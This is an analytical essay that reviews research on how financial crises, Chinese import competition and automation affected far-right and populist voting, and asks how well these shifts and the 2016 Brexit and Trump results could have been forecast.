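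Ordinary recessions had much smaller effects, but the comparison with very deep recessions that did not involve banks is less certain. Since 1950, such recessions have been associated with a 29% rise in the far-right vote after five years, compared with 36% for financial crises, but the 29% estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be zero or much higher. There is better evidence that voters turned against the government after banking crises but tended to rally behind it in other deep recessions. Funke and colleagues suggest that people blame banking crises on bad policy and favouritism, and resent the bailouts.

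Crises also made it harder to govern, at least after 1950. The governing parties' share of the vote fell by an average of 4.4 points, and there was about one more party in parliament. To measure how divided a parliament was, the three economists calculated the chance that two members picked at random belong to different parties. If party *i* has *nᵢ* of the *N* seats, this is

$$F = 1 - \sum_i \frac{n_i(n_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

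In a parliament of 100 members, *F* is 0.51 if two parties hold equal shares of the seats and 0.76 if four do. After a crisis *F* rose by about 0.06, a quarter of the difference between these examples. Where a government's vote share was 14.5 points lower, the country had on average one more major government crisis every three years. These are correlations in a small sample, but they fit the idea that governance capacity, a state's ability to pass decisions, raise revenue and carry out policy, declines when majorities shrink. Protests, riots and general strikes more than doubled, from about 1.2 to almost 3 a year per country.

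Anyone who had known these averages in 2008 could have correctly forecast a moderate gain for the far right, weaker governments and more protest. But the study appeared in 2015, seven years after Lehman Brothers failed. Even an earlier version would have described the average country and could not have shown which countries would have large movements.

### Did the effects fade?

In a November 2015 column, *The political aftermath of financial crises*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch called the first five years after a crisis critical. They reported that most effects then fade and are no longer statistically significant after a decade, and took comfort that the upheaval was "mostly temporary". A month later *The predictability of political extremism* (2015), a round-up by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, repeated this under the heading "Going forward". Since the crisis was still under way,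 it is reasonable to treat the claim as a forecast that the radical right would have fallen back to its pre-crisis level by about 2018.

The vote shares of the main radical-right party in eight countries that had banking crises in 2007–08 do not bear this out:

| Country and party | Before the crisis | About 5 years after | About 10 years after | Later election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Freedom Party | 11.0% (2006) | 20.5% (2013) | 26.0% (2017) | 28.9% (2024) |
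| France, National Front, later National Rally | 4.3% (2007) | 13.6% (2012) | 13.2% (2017) | 29.3% (2024) |
| Germany, AfD | did not exist | 4.7% (2013) | 12.6% (2017) | 20.8% (2025) |
| Netherlands, Party for Freedom | 5.9% (2006) | 10.1% (2012) | 13.1% (2017) | 16.7% (2025) |
| Portugal, Chega | did not exist | did not exist | 1.3% (2019) | 22.8% (2025) |
| Spain, Vox | did not exist | did not exist | 10.3% (April 2019) | 12.4% (2023) |
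| Sweden, Sweden Democrats | 2.9% (2006) | 12.9% (2014) | 17.5% (2018) | 20.5% (2022) |
| United Kingdom, UKIP, later Reform UK | 2.2% (2005) | 12.6% (2015) | 1.8% (2017) | 14.3% (2024) |
| Average | 3% | 9% | 12% | 21% |

Only UKIP lost support when forecast, and that was after it won the referendum on leaving the European Union, which removed its main purpose. The eight countries are not a random sample. Golden Dawn lost all its seats in 2019, and Ireland, which had one of the worst banking crises, has never had a large radical-right party. But the forecast was wrong in most of Western Europe. In these eight countries the average share rose by about 9 points in the first decade and by about 9 more since then.

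The underlying research can still be sound. Funke and colleagues estimated how much a banking crisis adds to the far-right vote, and that effect could fade while something else pushes the vote up. In 2015 more than a million refugees and migrants reached Europe, and the pandemic and high inflation followed. It is hard to explain Portugal and Spain by the crash alone, because the radical right appeared there only after the economy had recovered. The mistake was to infer that the upheaval was mostly temporary because the average effect of a crisis fades, since that conclusion also requires that no new shock arrives.

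The evidence that the far-right gain fades was also weaker than the column suggested. In the full study, the gain was still up to about 20% ten years after a crisis, compared with 30% to 40% at its peak. It was no longer statistically significant, partly because estimates become less precise further into the future. The lack of significance did not show that the gain had disappeared, and a forecaster using the central estimate would have expected perhaps half of it to remain.

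Once parties win seats, they also gain staff, television coverage and, in many countries, public money, and voters get used to them. This may help explain why the number of parties in parliament was the slowest measure to return to normal in the economists' results. In Germany, the two traditional governing blocs, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, won a combined 69% of the vote in 2005 and 45% in 2025. The combined share of Spain's two main parties fell from 84% in 2008 to 51% in December 2015. Spain held four general elections from that month to November 2019 because its parties could not agree on a lasting government.

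## 2016: Brexit, Trump and the measured effect of Chinese imports

On 23 June 2016 Britain voted by 51.9% to 48.1% to leave the European Union. On 8 November Donald Trump won the American presidency with 304 of the 538 electoral votes, although his Democratic opponent, Hillary Clinton, received almost 2.9 million more votes. Writers who warned in the 1990s of a revolt against open markets could not say when it would come. Most forecasters in 2016 expected the losing side to win, even though they knew the dates of the votes and had hundreds of polls.

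### The odds just before the votes

*Expert Predictions of the 2016 EU referendum* (Jennings and Fisher, 2016) reports a survey of 596 people, mostly political scientists, conducted between 24 May and 2 June. Of the respondents, 87% thought Remain was more likely to win and 5% thought Leave was, but when asked for a probability they gave Leave a 38% chance on average. They expected Remain to win by 55% to 45% on a turnout of 61%. Actual turnout was 72%.

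Their caution may have come from experience, because a similar panel had forecast 278 seats for the Conservatives before the 2015 general election, and the party won an outright majority. Betting markets gave Leave at most a 26% chance while the survey was running. The "superforecasters" of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, whose past forecasts had been measured as unusually accurate, gave it 11%, according to the political science site Good Authority (2016). On the last evening before the vote, Fisher and Shorrocks (2016), in *Final combined EU Referendum forecast*, averaged every usable forecast they could find and gave Remain a 66.5% chance.

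In the United States, several websites used state polls to estimate each candidate's probability of winning. The New York Times (2016) gave Clinton an 85% chance, and compared her chance of losing to that of a professional kicker missing a 37-yard field goal. Quanta Magazine (2016) described a public quarrel between Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight, who put Clinton's chance in the low 70s, and Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium, who put it over 99%.

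| Vote | Forecast | Chance given to the side that won | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Superforecasters, early June | 11% | 0.79 |
| Leave | Betting markets, 22 June | 23% | 0.59 |
| Leave | Models based on polls, 22 June | 32% | 0.47 |
| Leave | Expert survey, 24 May to 2 June | 38% | 0.38 |
| Leave | Voters' own expectations, final week | 45% | 0.30 |
| Trump | Princeton Election Consortium | under 1% | over 0.98 |
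| Trump | Huffington Post | 2% | 0.96 |
| Trump | PredictWise (betting markets) | 11% | 0.79 |
| Trump | The New York Times | 15% | 0.72 |
| Trump | FiveThirtyEight | 29% | 0.51 |

A forecast of 50% both times would have scored 0.25, better than everyone in the table. The voters' figure comes closest, but it is only the share of survey respondents who expected Remain to win. Splitting the "don't knows" evenly pulls that share towards 50%.

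Almost all these forecasts relied on polls, directly or through people who had read them. All seven final polls by British Polling Council members overstated the Remain vote (Research Live, 2016). In *Leave was always in the lead*, Clarke, Goodwin and Whiteley (2016) reanalysed 121 polls and concluded that, after correcting for differences in method, Leave had almost certainly been ahead throughout the last month, but they chose those corrections knowing the result. After the 2015 general election, many pollsters believed that telephone surveys were more accurate than internet ones, but in 2016 the internet surveys did better.

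According to Votamatic (2016), every American model based on polls had the same best guess, that Clinton would win 323 electoral votes. The models differed in the probability they gave her of winning. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a better chance because Silver trusted the polls less. For a hypothetical candidate leading by 3 points, the chance of winning is more than 99% if the polling average has a standard error of 1 point, 84% if it is 3 points and 73% if it is 5 points. That range is close to the spread between the Princeton and FiveThirtyEight forecasts.

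Polls in different states also tend to err in the same direction. If the polls have a one in ten chance of picking the wrong winner in each of three states, they will be wrong in all three one time in a thousand if the errors are independent, but one time in ten if they always occur together. Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than a point each, after most polls there had put Clinton ahead. Many state polls included too many graduates and did not correct for it, so they underrepresented voters without degrees in each state. Wang later admitted on the Princeton Election Consortium's site that he had set the shared error too low in July, when it had seemed a minor detail.

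### What a failed forecast shows

One miss proves very little about a forecaster. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) compare a forecaster who picks the right winner 75% of the time with a pundit who tosses a coin. After one election, the forecaster has only a 37.5% chance of having the better record. That chance takes 24 elections, or 96 years, to reach 95%. Results from individual states help much less than one might hope, because forecast errors are shared across states.

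A single result can still be evidence for one forecast over another if the two were far apart. Princeton gave Trump at most a 1% chance of winning and FiveThirtyEight gave him 29%, so his victory favours FiveThirtyEight's forecast by at least 29 to 1. This is good evidence that Princeton's forecast was overconfident, but it doesn't show that 29% was correct, since a forecast of 60% for Trump would have fitted the result better.

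People pair the Brexit vote with Trump's election because both were surprises. Betting markets gave Leave a 23% chance and Trump 11%, so if the votes were independent, the chance of both was less than 3%. But a fair count would include elections in which the favourite won, such as the French presidential election of 2017, when Emmanuel Macron beat Marine Le Pen by a larger margin than the polls had suggested.

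The forecasters also look better at predicting vote share than at predicting the winner. PollyVote, which combines several methods, gave Clinton 52.5% of the two-party vote, according to The Conversation's *The madness of crowds, polls and experts confirmed by Trump victory*. She won 51.1%. The 1.4-point error was small, but it was enough to get the president wrong. Grimmer and colleagues report that, on average in 2016 and 2020, forecasts based on the economy and the incumbent's record did better than those based on polls.

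None of these forecasts linked the vote to an economic shock. A pollster can predict that a town will vote for Trump without knowing that its furniture factory closed in 2004. Determining whether the closure affected the vote requires retrospective estimates, which economists had begun to produce shortly before 2016.

### How to measure exposure to Chinese imports

The best-known American comparison of more and less exposed places is by Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization*. They divided the country into commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work, and calculated the exposure of each zone *j* as

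$$\text{exposure}_j=\sum_k \frac{L_{jk}}{L_j}\,\Delta IP_k, \qquad \Delta IP_k=\frac{\Delta M_k}{Y_k+M_k-X_k}$$

Here *L<sub>jk</sub>*/*L<sub>j</sub>* is the share of the zone's jobs that were in industry *k* in 2000, and Δ*M<sub>k</sub>* is the growth in American imports from China in that industry. The denominator of the second fraction is what Americans bought from the industry in 1991, measured as domestic production plus imports minus exports.

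For example, suppose that imports of Chinese furniture grow by 20% of the total amount of furniture Americans bought before the shock. A zone with 4% of its jobs in furniture and no other competing industry has an exposure of 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 percentage points. A zone with 1% of its jobs in furniture has an exposure of 0.2 points. The actual average between 2002 and 2010 was 0.71 points, and a congressional district at the 75th percentile had 0.49 points more than one at the 25th. The job shares have to come from before the shock, because a zone that had lost its furniture jobs by 2010 would look unexposed if 2010 shares were used.

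Imports from China can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything. A housing boom raises furniture imports and furniture jobs together, which hides some of the damage from imports. Autor and colleagues therefore looked at the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If Chinese furniture sold better in all of them at once, the cause was probably in China, where factories were becoming more productive and trade barriers were falling. The economists predicted each zone's exposure to Chinese imports from these exports and the zone's job mix ten years earlier, then compared votes with only the predicted part of that exposure.

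The method works if demand for the same goods did not boom in all these countries at once, and if furniture-making towns were not already shifting politically for other reasons. To limit the second risk, the economists compared places in the same part of the country with similar shares of manufacturing, similar populations and similar past votes. The method also measures only differences between places, so it would not capture the effect of television reports about closed factories if they changed minds equally everywhere.

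### What happened in the exposed districts

The table compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th.

| Outcome | Extra change in the more exposed place | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout of registered voters | +2.6 points | 2002–2010 |
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience | +5.2 points | 2004–2012 |
| Campaign donations from the most liberal third of donors | +35% | 2002–2010 |
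| Campaign donations from the most conservative third | +23% | 2002–2010 |
| Chance of electing a Republican to the House | +11.8 points | 2002–2010 |
| Chance of electing a conservative Republican | +13.2 points | 2002–2016 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | +1.0 point | 2000–2016 |

Donations from moderate donors did not clearly change. Most of the seats that conservative Republicans gained came from moderate Democrats.

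The political effect depended on a county's racial and ethnic makeup. In counties with a non-Hispanic white majority, greater exposure to Chinese imports made a conservative Republican more likely to win. In other counties, it made a liberal Democrat 21.5 percentage points more likely to win, almost entirely in place of moderate Democrats. Republicans gained seats overall because 370 of the 432 districts had white majorities and the liberal Democrats mostly replaced other Democrats. A forecast of only whether the shock would help the left or the right would have missed this difference between counties.

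These estimates are less certain than they appear in the table. The Republican gain in the House is barely significant by the usual statistical test, and the gains for conservatives and in the presidential vote fall slightly short. The economists also caution that splitting the data by race makes false positives more likely, and call their evidence "strong though not definitive". Che and colleagues, using county votes from 1992 to 2010, had found that exposed counties moved towards Democratic candidates for Congress. Part of the difference is that a county can contain pieces of several districts, so its total vote is a poor guide to who wins seats.

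Autor and colleagues calculated that if Chinese import competition had grown half as much between 2000 and 2014, Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan, and so the presidency. The claim is arithmetically reasonable, but in an election this close anything worth a point could have decided the result, including a late news story. The estimated effect is also small compared with the other influences on votes. The change in the Republican share between 2000 and 2016 had a standard deviation of about 10 points across counties, and the gap in exposure accounts for 1 point. Even perfect knowledge of exposure in 2000 would have been little help in predicting which counties would swing to Trump.

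### Brexit and Western Europe

Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig of Bocconi University in Milan applied the same method to Europe, using Chinese exports to the United States to isolate the cause. *Global Competition and Brexit* (2018) found a higher Leave vote in British regions where Chinese imports had hit local industry harder. Leave's share was about two points higher in a region one standard deviation more exposed to those imports, according to VoxEU's *Globalisation and Brexit*. A uniform swing of two points to Remain would have reversed the result, so the same caution applies here as in Michigan.

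People in regions more exposed to Chinese imports were more likely to vote Leave, whatever their own circumstances. Neither the number of immigrants in a region nor the number of recent arrivals had an overall link with the Leave vote, though immigration from countries that had recently joined the EU did. In an earlier version of the study, Colantone and Stanig report that attitudes to immigration were more closely related to the import shock than to the number of immigrants in a region. Voters may well have blamed immigrants for losses that came from trade, although a comparison of regions cannot prove it.

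*The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (Colantone and Stanig, 2017) covered 76 elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007, when China's share of these countries' manufactured imports rose from about 1% to about 7%. Where the import shock was stronger, voters moved to the right, and nationalist and radical-right parties gained support. The shift was about the same among service workers and public employees, whose jobs Chinese factories did not threaten.

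Colantone and Stanig suggest that many people who lost from trade stopped believing promises of compensation, although economists had usually assumed that they would ask for it and so vote for the left. Mobile capital is hard to tax, as Rodrik had warned in 1997, and a politician who offers compensation in exchange for opening the market can drop it once the market is open. A tariff or a closed border looks like more reliable protection. Nationalist parties could offer that protection together with low taxes, which appealed to better-off voters. This account explains why people who had lost income would support parties that wanted a smaller welfare state, which the 1990s warnings mostly took for granted. But it fits the years before the financial crisis better than those after it, when the link between Chinese imports and votes weakened.

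### Jobs, status and values

Other scholars doubt that economic losses had much to do with either vote. In 2018 Diana Mutz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published a study of about 1,200 Americans who answered the same questions in 2012 and 2016. She reported that people who had lost a job or whose finances had worsened were no more likely than others to switch to Trump. Those who switched were more likely to think that whites, men or Christians faced discrimination, or to see China as a threat. She called this status threat, the fear among members of a dominant group that they are losing their position.

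Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argued more broadly in *Cultural Backlash* (2019) that younger and better-educated people in rich countries had become more liberal about sex, religion, race and national identity since the 1970s. As people with these liberal views approached a majority, older and less-educated people with traditional values felt like strangers in their own country and turned to authoritarian populists. In surveys of European voters, traditional values predicted support for populist parties better than income or class did.

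These findings conflict less with the trade studies than the titles suggest. Mutz tested whether people's own losses led them to change sides between 2012 and 2016. In Britain and Western Europe, the import shock shifted votes across whole regions, including among people who had lost nothing themselves. Most of the American shock was over by 2010, so voters it had already pushed to the right would not appear as switchers after 2012. Mutz also found little effect from some measures of local hardship, which counts against the economists, though the short window weakens this evidence. The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed her data and concluded that it could not separate status threat from material interests.

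The economists' main reply is that values are partly an effect of the shock. *The Economic Determinants of the "Cultural Backlash"* (Colantone and Stanig, 2018) links West Europeans' attitudes to import competition in their regions, and *Local economic shocks from globalisation are linked to an increase in authoritarian values* (Rickard and Scheve, 2021) describes a similar link in Britain. If lost factories make people more authoritarian, researchers who control for authoritarian values will wrongly conclude that factories don't matter. But liberal values also spread in places that Chinese imports never reached, and people have reacted against them there too. Norris and Inglehart also try to explain why populist parties have a large pool of potential voters at all, and comparing more and less exposed regions can't explain that.

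Gábor Scheiring and colleagues' 2024 review of 36 studies is the best attempt to weigh the economic causes. All 36 studies reported that economic insecurity (from trade, automation, austerity and other sources) had caused some of the rise in populism, often about a third. Such unanimity is suspicious, and Scheiring and colleagues did find signs that journals favour positive results, but the effect remained after they corrected for this. A third seems a reasonable upper estimate for economic insecurity as a whole, and trade accounts for only part of that. In *The Backlash of Globalization* (2021), Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig likewise conclude that trade was a significant driver but only one of several, along with technology, austerity, immigration and culture.

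For a forecaster, this means that even perfect knowledge of who would lose income would have left most of the populist rise unexplained.

### Why the revolt went right in some countries and left in others

In a July 2016 article, Rodrik wrote that the backlash was predictable and that its right-wing tilt was the bigger surprise. He attributed the tilt to the form globalisation took in each place. Divisions of income and class have usually helped the left, he argued, while divisions of race, religion and nationality help the right. In northern Europe and the United States, immigration overshadowed the other shocks, and Trump and Le Pen could link economic complaints to hostility towards Muslims. Latin Americans experienced globalisation as foreign investment, free trade and International Monetary Fund programmes, with little immigration from other cultures, and they elected left-wing populists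 in Venezuela, Bolivia and Ecuador. In Greece the conflict was about austerity imposed from outside, and in Spain most immigrants had until recently come from Latin America.

Rodrik also blamed the left. French Socialists had promoted the free movement of capital in the 1980s, Democrats had led financial deregulation in the United States, and neither had a programme to offer voters who were angry about the results.

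The explanation came after Brexit, and after left-wing parties had already risen in Greece and Spain, so fitting those cases doesn't count as forecasting them. But much of the information was available by about 2010, including where immigrants came from and which countries were in debt to the IMF. A forecaster using this rule then would have correctly expected the right to gain in Sweden and the left in Greece. The simpler lesson from Funke and colleagues' study of financial crises, that the far right gains, would have been right about Sweden but wrong about the main Greek revolt.

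The rule works poorly for some cases that Rodrik did not discuss. Hungary and Poland had few immigrants, and the right won there. In the United States the number of unauthorised immigrants had peaked in 2007, nine years before Trump won. Rodrik wrote of a "perceived threat", which covers these cases, but perceptions are much harder to measure in advance than arrivals, and politicians help to create them. The rule makes no clear prediction for Italy, which had both austerity and large arrivals by sea.

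Rodrik's account has had some tests since. Brazil had little immigration when it elected the right-wing Jair Bolsonaro in 2018, after a deep recession and a corruption scandal under the left, so his win looks more like voters punishing incumbents. Spain's radical right entered parliament in 2019. In Chile, by contrast, large numbers of Venezuelans arrived, immigration became a leading issue, and José Antonio Kast of the hard right won the presidency in December 2025, as Rodrik's reasoning implies. His account is useful as a conditional forecast that the right will gain if immigration becomes the main issue, but it is often harder to predict whether immigration will become the main issue.

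### The delay between the imports and the votes

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and by then the surge was largely over. Yet in 2004, 2006 and 2008, American districts exposed to Chinese imports were no more likely than others to have moved to the Republicans. Republican gains in these districts appeared suddenly in 2010 and lasted until at least 2016. Many candidates from the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, entered Congress in 2010. James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall studied Congress up to 2008 and found that members from exposed districts voted for more trade protection but were no more likely to lose their seats.

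Part of the delay probably comes from who was in power. A Republican was president until January 2009, so voters in exposed towns who wanted to punish the government had a reason to vote against Republicans in 2006 and 2008 and for them in 2010. The delay probably also depended on what voters could vote for. No major American party nominated a candidate who campaigned mainly against trade deals until 2016, and Britain held its referendum on EU membership that year only after David Cameron had promised one in 2013 and won the 2015 election. In Western Europe, where many electoral systems let small parties into parliament, exposed regions had already moved towards the radical right before 2008. The length of the delay seems to have depended at least as much on parties and electoral rules as on how fast the imports arrived.

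This makes the undated warnings of the 1990s hard to score on timing. Under a ten-year deadline, Luttwak's 1994 warning and Rodrik's 1997 warning would both have counted as false alarms in the United States. Under a twenty-year deadline, Trump's election came just in time for Rodrik's warning and two years too late for Luttwak's. The economists who might have updated the warnings were also late, as Autor, Dorn and Gordon Hanson published their main estimate of the local job losses in 2013. By the summer of 2016, a forecaster could have read that exposure to low-wage competition helped the far right in France and Germany, but that exposure to China helped the Democrats in American counties.

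A claim that a predicted reaction is only delayed needs evidence from before the reaction arrives, and in the American case there was some. By 2008, two years before any seats changed hands, about four-fifths of the eventual shift towards Fox News in areas exposed to Chinese imports had happened, and donations from both ends of the political spectrum were growing faster there.

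## Robots and votes since 2013

Economists worked out how Chinese imports had affected American politics only after most of the imports had arrived, whereas warnings about automation came in advance. In September 2013 two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the engineer Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and their colleagues judged whether machines could take over 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. Jobs counted as safer if they needed dexterity in awkward places, original ideas or skill with people.

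Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could do, but did not forecast how many jobs employers would automate or how anyone would vote. Many readers took their 47% figure as a forecast of job losses, and some added their own political forecasts.

### Riots and basic income

In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), the American software entrepreneur Martin Ford warned of a jobless future and proposed a guaranteed income. Andrew Yang, a businessman who sought the Democratic presidential nomination on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult, made a forecast that is easier to check. He told the *New York Times* in February 2018 that self-driving vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work within a few years, and that this alone would be enough to cause riots.

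Neither happened. The United States still had more than 2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2024. Between 2013 and 2024 the number of Americans on payrolls rose from about 136 million to about 158 million, and unemployment fell from 7.4% to 4%. The country did have riots in 2020, but they began after a police officer killed George Floyd. Demand for a basic income was weak. Swiss voters rejected one by 77% to 23% in June 2016, after a campaign in which some supporters marched dressed as robots, and Yang withdrew in February 2020 after winning less than 3% in the New Hampshire primary.

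*We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) reviews research estimating that each extra robot in an American local labour market eliminated about six jobs. The country had about 1.7 industrial robots per thousand workers in 2015, so even if that estimate held everywhere, robots would have removed about 1% of jobs. In Germany, new service jobs made up for the factory losses, though young people found fewer factory jobs to enter.

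Frey and Osborne's two-decade forecast for jobs runs until 2033, so it is too early for a final judgment. But their ranking of occupations by risk is already dated. They thought low-paid workers with little education were most at risk, whereas Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, notes early evidence that AI affects both routine and non-routine office work.

Frey and two co-authors thought Donald Trump's election might signal worse to come, Axios reported in *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018). Their article, *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018), warns of "further populist rebellion and a looming backlash against technology itself" unless governments spread the benefits of automation more widely. Brookings also expected "more stress to come" in *Automation perpetuates the red-blue divide*, and suspected that Republican areas felt it most.

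These forecasts include no dates or vote counts. The first half of Frey's has been accurate so far, since Trump won again in 2024 and far-right parties took more than 20% of the vote in that year's European Parliament election, according to *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* (Abou-Chadi, 2025). These results don't show how much automation contributed.

### Did robots elect Trump?

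Frey, Berger and Chen measured exposure to robots with the trade economists' method. They combined the growth in robots per thousand workers in each industry from 2011 to 2015 with the mix of jobs in each of 722 commuting zones. They compared the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016 across 3,108 counties.

Trump gained 1.3 points more in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots than in one at the 25th. With controls for the local population, industry and Chinese imports, and comparing only counties in the same state, the gap shrinks to 0.4 points. The gap is 0.9 points when the economists predict exposure from each zone's mix of jobs in 1980, which recent local shocks could not have altered. The average county moved 5.9 points towards the Republicans.

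Frey and colleagues used the 0.9-point version to estimate how the election would have gone with fewer new robots. If exposure had grown 10% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan. If it had grown 75% less, she would also have won Wisconsin, but not the presidency. For that she also needed Pennsylvania, which she would have won only if exposure had grown 95% less, and then by a hundredth of a percentage point, or several hundred votes. With the 0.4-point version, Trump would still have won Pennsylvania by about 0.4 points, along with Wisconsin and the presidency.

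The claim that robots swung the election depends on preferring the larger of two reasonable estimates. Another check, using robot adoption in ten European countries to predict adoption in America, doesn't settle the matter because its margin of error is too wide when all the controls are included. There is decent evidence that robots slightly increased support for Trump, but poor evidence that this decided the election.

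### Who counts as exposed in Western Europe

A car worker who loses his job to a robot and becomes a caretaker now has an occupation that robots hardly threaten. A researcher who looked only at his current job would count him as safe, although he is exactly the person whose vote automation might have changed. Anelli and his co-authors got round this by asking what job someone of the same age, sex, education and region would probably have held in the early 1990s, before most of the robots arrived. Their measure of exposure for person *i* is

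$$E_i=\Delta R\sum_j P_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

Here *P<sub>ij</sub>* is the chance that such a person would have worked in occupation *j*, *θ<sub>j</sub>* is a score for how easily machines can do that occupation, and Δ*R* is the recent growth in the country's stock of robots. Suppose the stock grows by 20%. A man with a 60% chance of factory work (score 0.9) and a 40% chance of driving (score 0.5) has an exposure of 0.2 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.15. A graduate with a 10% chance of factory work and a 90% chance of teaching (score 0.1) has an exposure of about 0.04. These figures are invented. For the real scores, the economists mostly used Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates, which therefore became part of the best-known test of automation's political effects.

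The table gives the main results on support for the radical right. The last row comes from a later version of the work, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), which covers 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. Bocconi University, where the three work, reported the figure.

| Comparison | Extra support for the radical right |
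|---|---|
| Region one standard deviation more exposed | +1.8 points |
| Person one standard deviation more exposed, Frey and Osborne's scores | +2.8 points |
| Person one standard deviation more exposed, scores from workers' own views of new technology | +1.3 points |
| Person at the 75th percentile of exposure against one at the 25th (2021) | +3.5 points |

Average support for these parties was only 5% to 6%, so the effects are relatively large, but they depend on the method used. Replacing Frey and Osborne's scores with workers' own views halves the estimate for individuals. The regional estimate would be under 1 point without a correction for firms buying more robots in good times, when voters tend to stay with mainstream parties.

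In the 2019 version, a one standard deviation increase in exposure lowered support for the pro-trade left and the liberal right by about 1.4 points each, and raised support for right-wing parties that opposed open trade and European integration by 2.3 points. Left-wing parties with the same objections gained almost nothing. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract, less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

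### Fear of decline

In 2019 four political scientists in Helsinki and Paris examined surveys from 11 West European countries and found that people in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to vote for the radical right, most clearly if they said they were coping on their income. Those who found it very difficult to manage tended to abstain instead. As automation risk rose from 0 to 0.6 on a scale of 0 to 1, the chance of a radical-right vote rose by about 4 points, while the chance of voting for a major right-wing party fell by 16. The study compared people in different jobs rather than following them over time, so it cannot show that the risk caused the vote. *Dualization and electoral realignment* (Häusermann 2019) describes a similar divide. Insecure work is most common among service workers, who mostly abstain, while the radical right has grown mainly through skilled and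 routine workers in manufacturing.

Kurer (2020), in *The Declining Middle*, followed the same people in Germany, Switzerland and Britain over time. Routine workers, such as machine operators and clerks, make up 25% to 30% of the workforce in rich democracies. Most of them keep their jobs until they retire, and the occupations shrink because employers hire fewer replacements. Workers who stayed in these jobs and saw others catch up or pull away became more likely to support right-wing populists, while those who lost their jobs responded with economic demands. *Who is left behind?*, which tracks people's rank in the income distribution, also finds that losing relative position, rather than worsening finances, is the main economic source of radical-right support.

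In a 2017 conference abstract for an early version of his work, Kurer reported that support for these parties declined once people left routine jobs, whether for better or worse work. He predicted that the shrinking of the middle class would not necessarily help right-wing populists in the long run. Routine jobs have kept disappearing since then, and the far right has grown. His finding about individuals may still be right, in which case most of the growth has come from other voters or other causes.

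These studies all cover people who lost out or feared they would, but *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, covers everyone in work. It uses a British survey that followed the same people between 1997 and 2017, and figures on how much computing and communications equipment each industry owned. When an industry invested more, wages rose for most of its workers, mainly the better educated, without much extra unemployment. These workers became more likely to vote, to support whichever party was in government and to support the Conservatives. Unskilled workers in the same industries showed some movement towards UKIP. Forecasters who discussed only the losers therefore missed a larger group that made politics more stable.

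### Why the losers did not turn left

Standard models of voting assume that people who lose income want more redistribution and vote for parties that offer it. They predicted opinions well, as several studies have found that workers at risk of automation want the government to do more to reduce inequality. But they predicted votes badly. Anelli and his co-authors found no gain for left-wing parties in the 2019 version of their study, and in the 2021 version they found a smaller gain for the radical left than for the radical right.

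The failure isn't complete. Owen (2020) found that workers in routine jobs, which both automation and foreign production threaten, favoured redistribution and protection and supported either the left or right-wing populists. Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, found the same split in 20 waves of an international survey. According to a summary published under the same title by IFOW, a British research institute, she argues that material losses push people to the left, while a loss of status pushes them towards the populist right.

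Gingrich also tested whether compensating workers exposed to automation changed how they voted. Governments had variously offered early retirement, expanded public services or made workers harder to dismiss, but these differences had little effect. Where spending and regulation did matter, exposed workers voted more for both the left and right-wing populists. This doesn't prove that compensation fails, because countries chose their policies for many reasons and nobody knows how the same workers would have voted without it. But it gives little support to Frey's hope that sharing the gains would prevent a rebellion. Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work* had predicted that existing labour market policies "will do little to appease these fears", and the size of the radical right in generous welfare states fits that forecast.

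Anelli and his co-authors offer several reasons why the left did not benefit. As with trade, voters doubted promises of compensation, especially once the financial crisis had left governments short of money. Left-wing parties had moved closer to the right on welfare and were courting graduates. Trade unions, which used to connect factory workers to the left, had lost members. Piero Stanig, one of the three, told Dolan (2022), in *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, that he suspected union decline was part of the answer but was still collecting data to test it.

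Psychologists have found experimental evidence for another reason. They asked people to choose which workers a company should lay off, and participants picked more immigrants when the cause was automation than when it was a general restructuring. This reaction suits nationalist parties, but choices about hypothetical layoffs are weak evidence of how people vote.

Money may also not replace what a job provides. Jacobs, of Oxford and Google DeepMind, surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that a fifth of workers would keep their job even if offered 120% of their salary to leave. That would help explain why transfers don't calm people down, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most workers would leave for their full salary.

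### Machines or imports?

In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, job losses from trade produced far more demand for protection than the same losses from technology. Voters who do not blame machines for lost jobs might seem unlikely to change their votes because of automation. Trump barely mentioned technology in 2016, and British parties rarely discussed digital change in their manifestos. One exception was Marine Le Pen, who said in 2017 that robots could replace many unqualified workers.

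Gallego and colleagues reply that workers can react to a change in their job without knowing what caused it. For example, someone whose pay has stalled can vote against the government out of general dissatisfaction. Some people do blame machines. In a 2014 survey of jobless Americans aged 25 to 54, 35% said technology replacing jobs was a reason they were out of work, slightly more than the share who mentioned jobs moving overseas.

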